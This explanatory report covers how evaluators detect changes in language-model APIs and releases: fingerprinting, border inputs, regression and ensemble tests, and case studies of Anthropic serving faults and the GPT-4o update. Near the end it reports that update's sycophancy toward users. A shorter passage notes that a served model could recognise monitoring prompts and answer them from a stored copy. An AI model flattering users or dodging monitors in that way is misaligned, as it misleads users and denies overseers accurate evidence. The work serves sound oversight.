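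Log-probability tracking had an AUC of 0.915, against 0.670 for Model Equality Testing and 0.878 for a test of 100 algebra questions. The confidence intervals for tracking and the algebra test overlap, but the algebra test would cost $332 a year. Tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. It was much worse at detecting fine-tuning with small adapters, which in one model changed the weights about 3,000 times less in the first step.

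Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, they therefore propose B3IT, a method that needs only the output token. It relies on border inputs, which are prompts whose two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. To find them, they send many very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keep those whose answers differ.

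Low temperature makes a tie between two tokens very sensitive to small changes in the model. If one token's logit leads the other's by *d*, its probability at temperature *T* is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*/*T*)). Suppose a change to the model turns an exact tie into a lead of 0.01. At temperature 1, the leading token's probability rises from 50% to 50.2%. At temperature 0.01 it rises to 73%, and at 0.001 to almost 100%. On an ordinary prompt, where one token already leads clearly, low temperature always produces that token, so a small change is invisible.

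The evaluator records 50 answers to each of five border inputs, then collects three new answers to each at every check. If two answers to an input are equally likely, three new answers will all match a quarter of the time, so relying on a single input would cause frequent false alarms. All five inputs would give three matching answers in the same check only about once in 1,000 checks. In tests on nine models, this method, B3IT, reached an AUC of about 0.9, and 0.87 for detecting a single step of fine-tuning.

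The researchers found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, using searches of up to 2,000 prompts. The search at temperature 0 relies on small variations in how the model is served to reveal the ties. It would fail on a fully deterministic server, but the evaluator could compare that server's outputs exactly.

**Stability Monitor**, described in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026), sends the same prompts to every endpoint. It converts the short answers into vectors, lists of numbers that represent the text, which together form a fingerprint. It compares each new fingerprint with a baseline using the energy distance, which is twice the average distance between old and new answers, minus the average distance among the old answers, minus the average distance among the new ones. A permutation test turns this into a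 p-value.

Repeated checks create many chances for a false alarm. At the 5% level, hourly tests of an unchanged model would produce about 438 false alarms a year. Leshin and colleagues therefore accumulate evidence with e-values, scores whose average is at most 1 when nothing has changed. If these scores are properly combined over time, the combined score for an unchanged model has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the evaluator checks. But every comparison uses the same baseline, so the p-values aren't independent, and one unusual baseline could make an unchanged model look changed in a whole series of comparisons.

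In controlled trials, the monitor detected a new model family, a new version, an 8-bit copy and a different serving engine at the next fingerprint. Detecting a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints, or 14,400 requests, because the drop changes the probability of any one token only slightly. In the three-token example from the opening section, it raises the probability of the most likely token from 69% to 73%.

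### Deciding what an alarm means

These methods don't rank changes by how much they matter. Leshin and colleagues' monitor needed 17 fewer fingerprints to detect a change of engine than to detect the change of temperature, although a change of engine is usually harmless. In December 2025 the monitor flagged a model served by Parasail, whose staff confirmed that they had moved the model to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. The alarm was correct, but it didn't show whether the answers had become better or worse.

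A method that can detect one step of fine-tuning will also detect many harmless changes. Chauvin and colleagues accept this because they consider any systematic change worth disclosing. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model has become less safe also needs a way to tell harmful changes from harmless ones.

One remedy is to base the threshold on harmless serving variation. When Chauvin and colleagues tracked log probabilities on 189 commercial endpoints for over four months, they reported a change only if a reading was at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average and passed a fixed minimum. They found 37 suspected changes. No provider confirmed any of them, and one was probably a change in how the service displayed tokens, since the probabilities stayed the same.

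The recent average covered 100 hourly readings, or about four days, so a rare but harmless move to new hardware would still look like a change. The recent past may also include changes that weren't harmless. For an open-weight model, the evaluator can build a better floor by running the published weights on several types of GPU and several inference engines. The floor also has to suit the endpoint. In November 2025, nearly every fingerprint of one Kimi model served by DeepInfra triggered an alarm, while the same model served by its developer, Moonshot, triggered none.

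Another option is to compare only the features that matter. Gao and colleagues note that their test can compare whether answers are correct instead of whether tokens match, so it detects only changes in accuracy. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the MMD to the tools an agent chooses. The null hypothesis can also allow for small differences, and *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) cites several such robust MMD tests. The evaluator still has to choose how much difference to allow.

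The most practical remedy is to run a second test of behaviour after each alarm, as Chauvin and colleagues recommend. They found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, which is rare enough for the second test to be large. The evaluator has to prepare for it before the alarm by saving several answers from the current version to every test item, so that the new answers can be paired with them.

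The first alarm can also miss harmful changes. A provider could shorten answers without affecting the first token, or recognise the monitoring prompts and answer them from a stored copy. The behaviour test is therefore worth running occasionally even when no alarm has sounded.

Outside evidence rarely confirms an alarm. B3IT flagged 8 of 53 endpoints over 23 days, and a public changelog explained one of them. Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model twice its size.

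### Serving faults at Anthropic

A change in hardware or routing can also do real harm. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of worse answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes the causes, which Anthropic published that September:

- A routing error sent some requests to servers set up for a different context length (the amount of text a model can take in). At the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4.
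- A misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips corrupted some output. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from August 25 to 28, and Sonnet 4 until September 2.
- A fault in a compiler, the software that translates the model's code for the chips, disrupted the selection of likely tokens. It affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Anthropic said it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. None of the faults involved new weights. The company runs Claude on three kinds of hardware under what it calls "strict equivalence standards". An evaluator who classed all routing and hardware changes as harmless would have dismissed the alarms caused by these faults.

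A fault that affects only some requests is hard to detect from average scores. According to *a postmortem of three recent issues*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's account, a routing error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests when it began on August 5, and a load balancing change on August 29 made it much more common. If misrouted requests scored 20 points lower on a test, the average would have fallen by 0.16 points at first and by 3.2 points at the peak.

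The summary also describes the routing as "sticky", meaning a user's later requests tended to go to the same server as the first. Ten requests from one account could therefore all reach healthy servers or all reach faulty ones. A monitor should spread its requests over several accounts and times of day, and look at the worst answers as well as the average.

In a later case, monitoring the API would have revealed nothing wrong, because the changes affected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but not the API. In March and April 2026, Anthropic lowered the tool's default reasoning effort, released a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, and added an instruction to keep answers short. All three changes harmed results. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that users' complaints were at first hard to distinguish from normal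 variation in feedback.

### LiveNerf, a frozen panel of questions

LiveNerf is a small public project that repeats the same test every day to check whether a model gets worse after release. Its developer, NinjaHawk (2026), reported the first results in *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*. The project began about two and a half days after Anthropic released Opus 5.5. It screened 2,336 questions by running each one four times, and the model was always right or always wrong on about 97% of them. The project kept a fixed panel of 78 questions that the model sometimes got right.

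| Period | Typical answer length (median, in tokens) | Share correct | Difference from the first ten days, in points (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ten days | 588 | 58.4% | – |
| Second ten days | 606 | 59.2% | +0.7 (± 1.8) |
| Third ten days | 594 | 57.1% | −1.5 (± 1.8) |

Neither change is significant, but the minimum detectable change was about 6.6 points per ten-day period, partly because the project requires 99% confidence. The panel is more sensitive than that figure suggests, because a fall of 6.6 points on its 78 questions equals only 0.2 points on the original 2,336 if no other answers change. But the panel could miss a fault that causes wrong answers to questions the model used to get right every time.

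As positive controls, the project also lowered the model's reasoning effort from high to medium, which reduced accuracy by 4.2 ± 3.9 points, and from high to low, which reduced it by 8.3 ± 4.5 points. Neither drop is clear evidence by itself. The model's output shrank by 26% at medium and 62% at low, a much clearer change. The steady token counts in the table are therefore better evidence that Anthropic did not quietly lower the effort setting than the accuracy scores are.

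Replacing Opus 5.5 with the older Opus 5 changed accuracy by −3.8 ± 6.3 points, so accuracy did not distinguish the two models in that trial. NinjaHawk concludes that the test can't rule out such a swap. The daily data contain more answers, but nobody has shown that they are enough to do so. LiveNerf also uses one fixed version of Claude Code, which helps isolate changes in the served model but would hide faults introduced by later versions of the tool.

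A review of 80 questions, including two that the project later excluded, found eight answer keys that seemed wrong and about 30 ambiguous questions. NinjaHawk kept the panel unchanged and published the problems, because removing questions after seeing the results could have biased the comparison. A wrong key affects every period equally, so it doesn't create a false change, but the model's score will fall if it learns the true answer.

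## Regression testing when outputs cannot match exactly

LiveNerf's daily run of the same questions resembles regression testing, which programmers use to check that a change to a program hasn't broken something that used to work. They store a set of inputs with the correct outputs and rerun the program on those inputs after every change. If a tax calculator returned 412.50 for a stored income yesterday and returns 412.05 today, the latest change probably introduced a fault. Ziftci and Cavalcanti, two engineers at Google, point out that the method assumes deterministic tests, which always pass or always fail when nothing has changed.

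Language models don't always reproduce their earlier outputs exactly, and neither do many ordinary programs, even when they are working correctly. Software firms mostly respond to a failed test by running it again. Climate scientists instead measure how much a correct program's output varies.

### Flaky tests

Programmers call a test flaky if it can both pass and fail on the same code. In 2016 Google reported that almost 16% of its tests were flaky to some degree, and that about 84% of changes from pass to fail involved a flaky test. Its engineers kept fixing flaky tests, but new ones appeared about as fast. Google reported in another post that larger tests are more likely to be flaky, which suggests that tests of agents that run for hours may be especially flaky.

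*The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (2023) reports that developers of Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, are expected to investigate a failure only if the test fails consistently across five reruns. Flaky tests don't block a change. This policy saves a lot of work, because the average build has 250 flaky tests, while a failing build has on average only one test that reveals a fault.

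But real faults can be intermittent too. If a fault makes a test fail 30% of the time, five runs will all fail only 0.24% of the time. Even when a fault shows up in 80% of runs, this rule will miss it about two times out of three. A new failure can also reveal a real fault even if the test has been flaky before. All the Chromium builds studied had at least one fault, and in 81.7% of them, some of the tests that revealed faults had been flaky in earlier builds. Existing methods for detecting flaky tests wrongly classed 76.2% of the failures caused by real faults as flaky. According to *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (2021), developers who lose trust in their tests start to ignore them and release broken features.

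Rerunning a failed test until it passes is even worse for language models than for ordinary software, because the failure rate is often what the evaluator wants to know. If a model gives a harmful answer in 30% of runs, that rate is part of the model's behaviour, not a defect in the test. The evaluator should compare how often each item passes before and after the change.

Even many reruns can miss a rare test failure or a rare harmful reply. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) used 10,000 runs and notes that even this many doesn't guarantee finding every flaky test.

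Failures also tend to come in groups. Parry and Hilton (2025), in *Systemic Flakiness*, studied 810 flaky tests and found that 75% belonged to clusters that failed together, averaging 13.5 tests each. Tests in a cluster often shared a cause. In a model evaluation, a dozen failures during one server fault are closer to one independent observation than to twelve.

### How climate scientists test a changed program

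A climate model simulates the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice. A tiny rounding difference at the start eventually makes the simulated weather completely different, although the long-run climate stays the same. *OP-E8.4 Moving Beyond Bit-for-bit*, from the American climate modelling project E3SM, distinguishes code changes that leave every digit of the output the same, changes that alter the digits but not the climate, and changes that alter the climate. Only the last kind needs an extensive review, but the project had no good way to recognise it and so had to review every change that altered any digits.

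The Community Earth System Model, an American climate model with about 1.5 million lines of code at the time, had the same problem. To check a new computer, its developers used to simulate about 400 years and ask a senior scientist to judge the results. Baker, Hammerling and colleagues replaced this with a statistical test in *A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model* (2015).

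They first ran the accepted version 151 times on a trusted machine, simulating one year each time. The runs, together called an ensemble, differed only in random changes to the starting air temperature of about 10⁻¹⁴, far too small to affect the climate. The test then has five steps:

1. For each run, average each of 120 atmospheric variables over the year and the globe.
2. Subtract the ensemble's mean for that variable and divide by its standard deviation, so that temperatures and wind speeds are on the same scale.
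3. Convert the 120 variables into uncorrelated combinations, called principal components, and keep the 50 along which the ensemble varies most.
4. Run the new version three times, and mark every component that is more than two standard deviations from the ensemble's mean.
5. Fail the new version if at least three components are each marked in two or more of the three runs.

The third step is necessary because many of the variables rise and fall together, so counting them separately would count one difference several times. It also catches unusual combinations. *The ensemble consistency test* (Price-Broncucia, Baker and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of heavy rain and a cloudless sky, both normal separately but very odd together. The method needs more runs than variables, which is why the ensemble was so large.

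The pass rule keeps false alarms rare. If a component follows a bell curve, one run falls more than two standard deviations from the mean about 4.6% of the time, and at least two runs out of three do so 0.6% of the time. With 50 independent components, three or more would fail in about 0.35% of tests. Baker and colleagues chose the settings by simulation to give a false alarm rate of 0.5%.

They then tried the method on changes whose effects they thought they knew, and on some they were unsure about.

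| Change | Versions tested | Components failing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different compiler, or optimisation or threading switched off | 5 | 0 to 2 | All passed |
| Physical settings expected to alter the climate | 11 | 1 to 45 | 10 failed |
| Other supported computers | 9 | 0 to 5 | 6 passed, 3 failed |
| More aggressive compiler optimisation | 3 | 1, 1 and 38 | 2 passed, 1 failed |

The compiler version that made 38 components fail probably had a fault, and the developers avoided that version. The three computers that failed were close to the threshold, and two of them, Mira and Bluewaters, passed some repeated tests and failed others. A later study traced the failures on Mira to an instruction that multiplies and adds in one operation, and so rounds once instead of twice, and found that Mira passed with the instruction disabled.

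The method has also exposed real mistakes. An early version of the test gave a decisive failure on Mira and passed everywhere else, which led the developers to an error in the code for generating clouds that appeared only on computers that store the bytes of a number in the opposite order to most machines. A new version of the sea ice model was supposed to leave the climate unchanged, but 19 or 20 principal components failed with every compiler tested, compared with at most one for the old version. The developers found several errors that separate tests of the ice model had missed.

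### A faster test, and what each one misses

One physical setting in the table passed although the scientists expected it to fail. It controls how quickly small-scale motion dies away, so it affects extremes such as heavy rain more than yearly global averages. *Nine time steps* (Milroy, Baker and colleagues, 2018) introduced a version of the test that detects this change. It simulates about five hours and uses the final values instead of yearly averages. The reference ensemble has 350 runs, but each takes about a seventieth of the computing time.

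Milroy and colleagues did 30 runs for each of many changes and tested every possible set of three runs. The table shows how often some of these changes failed each of the two tests.

| Change | One-year test | Nine-step test |
|---|---|---|
| The small-scale motion setting | 33.0% | 100% |
| Bare glacier ice made black (0.36% of the grid) | 12.8% | 96.3% |
| Another random number generator | 4.7% | 99.4% |
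| Land and sea north of 57° made black | 41.6% | 0.1% |

The short test is more sensitive, but it also fails changes that don't matter in the long run, such as a new random number generator. The short test misses the blackened north because the simulation starts on January 1, when the region is almost entirely dark. Milroy and colleagues had to invent that example because every realistic change they tried that passed the short test also passed the long one. They therefore recommend starting with the short test and running the long one only if the short one fails.

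The choice of ensemble matters as much as the length of the run. The original 151 runs differed only by effects the size of rounding errors, so they measured a noise floor. Later work showed that the one-year test was more accurate when the ensemble contained equal numbers of runs from three compilers, which added variation from accepted software differences.

### How far the method carries over to language models

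A language model also magnifies rounding differences until whole texts diverge, while its average behaviour hardly changes. An operator replacing a kernel, GPU or serving engine could copy the climate test quite closely. They would run the accepted setup many times with different batch sizes and sampling seeds, record a few dozen measures such as refusal rates, answer lengths and accuracy by subject, and check whether the new setup's results fall within the spread. Most of the work goes into running the accepted setup, so each new setup would need only a few runs.

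But the parts of the atmosphere affect one another far more than the behaviours of a language model do. Price-Broncucia and colleagues report that it is very hard to find a realistic change to the atmosphere that leaves all the global averages unchanged. Kaplan's study of drift, by contrast, showed that fine-tuning can easily make a model more self-interested without a measurable drop in its overall score. Averages also hid the effects of some changes in the ocean component of climate models, so the test for that component compares individual places. An evaluator should likewise compare each behaviour separately.

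The climate test also checks whether the new version can be distinguished from the old one. A new language model nearly always can be, because its developer meant to change it. Price-Broncucia and colleagues note that even for a climate model, a failure doesn't show which version is correct. The developers of the Community Earth System Model generate a new ensemble when they make a scientific change that they know will alter the simulated climate, which happens several times a year on average. A language model developer who did the same at every release would have no stable reference.

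### Negative flips between model releases

Most releases improve the average score but still get some questions wrong that the old version answered correctly. These errors are called negative flips. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) traces the idea to a 2021 paper on image recognition that aimed at "regression-free" updates. Another group applied it to language processing the same year. In 2024 a third group trained an adapter to make a new language model more compatible with its predecessor.

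The negative flip rate is the share of items the old version got right that the new version gets wrong. These negative flips are the losses in McNemar's test, so harmless changes cause them too. The counts that Kübler and colleagues published for the 8B model give a rate of 1.5% for the rerun and 10.2% for the FP8 copy. A new release with a rate of 10% may therefore be no less consistent with the old version than a compressed copy of it.

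Sheng and Lu studied whether an operator could predict which correct answers an update would turn wrong. They compared six pairs of old and new open models, mostly with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on six benchmarks. The new models' average scores were 4 to 29 points higher. But in the five updates other than the much larger one from Llama 2 to Llama 3, each new model failed 10 to 17 of the HumanEval programming problems that its predecessor had solved. Some of these new failures are probably noise, since the researchers ran each model only once per item.

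The warning signs tested included the new model's confidence in its answer and the difference between the probabilities the two versions assigned to the same text. Confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics. Comparing probabilities helped more often with programming and harder mathematics, but no sign was best for every update.

The warnings were also weaker without an answer key. Among MMLU-Pro questions that the old model had got right, the new model's confidence was lower on a flipped question than on an unflipped one 82% to 85% of the time. Among all questions, the figure was only 59% to 63%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Low confidence also flags questions that both versions get wrong, which aren't negative flips.

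As a practical test, Sheng and Lu sent the riskiest 10% of items back to the old model. Only one of the three cases they highlight had a clear net gain, which was 1.8 points on HumanEval, or about three problems. Going back to the old model fixes some negative flips but loses answers that only the new model gets right. For now, a stored set of questions with known answers finds regressions more reliably.

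### Testing prompts when the provider changes the model

A company that builds on someone else's model has to test the whole application. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) stresses that people usually evaluate coding agents as models but deploy them as systems, and that many apparent model failures start elsewhere in the system. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) warns that a model update can silently change behaviour that an operator has already validated. It recommends regression tests across updates for general office assistants, because their tasks and underlying models keep changing.

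The stored tests should check what the application needs instead of exact wording. A shop's assistant might have to return a valid order number, quote the current refund period and never promise a refund itself. An application that directly runs code written by a model needs a test that runs the code exactly as the model returns it. Otherwise, the tests could miss a change like the formatting marks GPT-4 began adding around its code.

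An operator that also rewrites the prompt for the new model should test the old prompt on the new model first. Suppose the assistant meets all its requirements on 94% of test cases with the old prompt and old model, 88% with the old prompt and new model, and 95% with the new prompt and new model. The model update lowered the pass rate by 6 points, and the new prompt raised it by 7. Without testing the old prompt on the new model, the operator would see only a 1-point improvement and wouldn't know that the application now depends on the new wording.

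### A procedure for every release

Before the first release, the evaluator freezes the items, prompts, settings and grading rules, and stores several answers from the reference model to every item. The items should cover every behaviour that could block a release. The training team shouldn't see all of them, because a model can improve on familiar questions without improving elsewhere. When new risks appear, the evaluator adds new items and runs the reference model on them, but keeps the old items.

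At each release, the evaluator repeats the null comparison by running the reference model again alongside the new version and comparing the reference model's new answers with its stored ones. If the reference model appears to have changed, the evaluator has to find the fault in the test before judging the new version. Each release also needs a new positive control.

The evaluator sets an equivalence margin for each behaviour before seeing any results. Rerunning a failed test until it passes makes it more likely that an unacceptable release will be approved. An update whose true loss equals the margin has a 5% chance of passing a single non-inferiority test, but a 14% chance of passing at least one of three independent attempts. If there is a good reason to collect more data, the evaluator should analyse the old and new results together, using a method that accounts for the additional analysis.

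Sequential testing, such as with the e-values in Stability Monitor, lets an evaluator check results as they arrive without increasing the risk of a false alarm. The evaluator can start with a score of 1, multiply it by 1.2 for every loss and by 0.8 for every gain, and stop if it reaches 20. This limits the false alarm rate to 5% if the items are independent. After 43 losses and 21 gains, the score is about 23, so the evaluator can reject the release without running the remaining items. A low score doesn't justify approving the release early, because showing that the overall loss is below the margin still takes the full number of items.

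Repeated releases also increase the risk of a false alarm. If ten harmless releases each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 40%. With the climate test's rate of 0.5%, it is about 5%.

**Comparing each release with the original model can reveal accumulated losses.** Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful requests, and each of ten updates lowers that rate by 0.2 percentage points. The developer tests every update on 10,000 prompts and accepts it if the largest plausible loss since the previous release is below 0.5 points. It also calculates the total loss since the original model and sets a limit of 1 point. The table assumes that 2% of answers switch between refusal and compliance from one release to the next, that 3% differ in this way between the original and later releases, and that each measured loss equals the true one.

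| Release | True total loss | Largest plausible loss since previous release | Largest plausible loss since original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 points | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.43 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.43 | 2.28 |

Every update passes the comparison with its predecessor, and none of the ten losses is statistically significant. But the tenth release complies with 4% of harmful requests, twice the original's 2%. Comparing each release with the original would have stopped the fourth.

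The losses add up this quickly because they all go in the same direction. If each update moved the rate up or down at random by 0.2 points, the typical total after ten would be only about 0.6 points. An evaluator who plots the difference from the original at every release can often tell which pattern is occurring before the total reaches its limit.

Sometimes the developer wants a measure to change, for example because the original model refused too many harmless requests. The developer can then set a new reference value for that measure and record the reason, but should keep the other reference values unchanged. A developer who keeps the original model's weights and answers can check later whether the decision was right.

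### GPT-4o and a behaviour that nobody tested

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

OpenAI had tested the model with questions on mathematics, programming, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. It had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, but no test in the release process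 measured sycophancy.

Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI chose the favourable measurements over their impressions and released the update. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. The company changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

None of the measurements targeted the behaviour that changed, so a larger sample or a better noise floor wouldn't have helped. The A/B test may have favoured the update because people often like being agreed with. That preference had probably also helped cause the problem. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

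Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The effects may have added up, as in the table of ten releases, though here the changes were released together. Developers therefore need to test the combined version for every behaviour that matters, even if each change has already passed on its own.

OpenAI afterwards added sycophancy tests to its release process, much as programmers do when they turn every fault they find into a permanent regression test. A developer that has kept its old models can run a new test on each of them to find out when the behaviour began to change. OpenAI also promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good.
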